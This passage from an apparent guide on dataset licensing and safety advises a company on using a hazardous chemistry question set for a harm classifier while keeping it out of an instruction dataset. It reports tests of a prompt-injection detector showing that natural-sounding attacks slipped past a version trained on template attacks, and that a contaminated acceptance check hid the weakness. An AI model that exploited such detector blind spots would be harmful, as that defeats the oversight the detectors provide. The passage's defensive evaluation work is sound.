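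Even for the classifier, the company should not just add the questions labeled "dangerous". If all its harmless examples are everyday messages, the classifier may learn that anything with four answer options is dangerous. Teke's model, whose tasks include spotting prompt injections (messages written to make an AI system ignore its instructions), shows how easily this kind of mistake happens. Teke tested three versions of the model on 217 attacks and 201 harmless messages that resembled attacks.

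| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless look-alikes passed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 205 of 217 | 70 of 201 |
| Second, with harmless look-alikes added to training | 106 of 217 | 195 of 201 |
| Third, with conversational attacks added instead | 194 of 217 | 128 of 201 |

The first version blocked most of the harmless messages. The second let through about half of the attacks, probably because only the harmless training examples sounded like real users. The training attacks were templates or short translated prompts, so the model seems to have learned to classify natural-sounding messages as harmless. It had still passed its acceptance check almost perfectly, because the attacks in the check came from the same collections as those in the training data.

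The company should therefore train the classifier on 1,500 of the chemistry questions without their answers, along with harmless chemistry questions in the same format and both dangerous and harmless requests in the style of real users. It should test the classifier on realistic requests as well as the 500 reserved questions. It should leave the question set out of the instruction dataset, search the other sources for copies, and tell customers that it has done so. Customers who want the questions for testing can get them from the university.

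A manifest entry that reads "MIT, approved" cannot express this decision. The company could record it with a separate entry for each part of the set and a column for each product:

| Part of the set | Licence | Is it a test? | Hazard screening | Classifier | Instruction dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | MIT | Yes | By the makers | 1,500 allowed | Blocked |
| Answer key | MIT | Yes | By the makers | Blocked | Blocked |
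| Written solutions | MIT | Derived from one | None | Blocked | Blocked |

A build program like Teke's could read these columns and stop when someone adds a blocked file to the wrong product. It would also require a new decision if the company later wanted to publish the classifier's training data, since outside developers could train chatbots on it. The program would miss the same questions under another name in a purchased collection, so the company would still need the text search and someone to review its matches.
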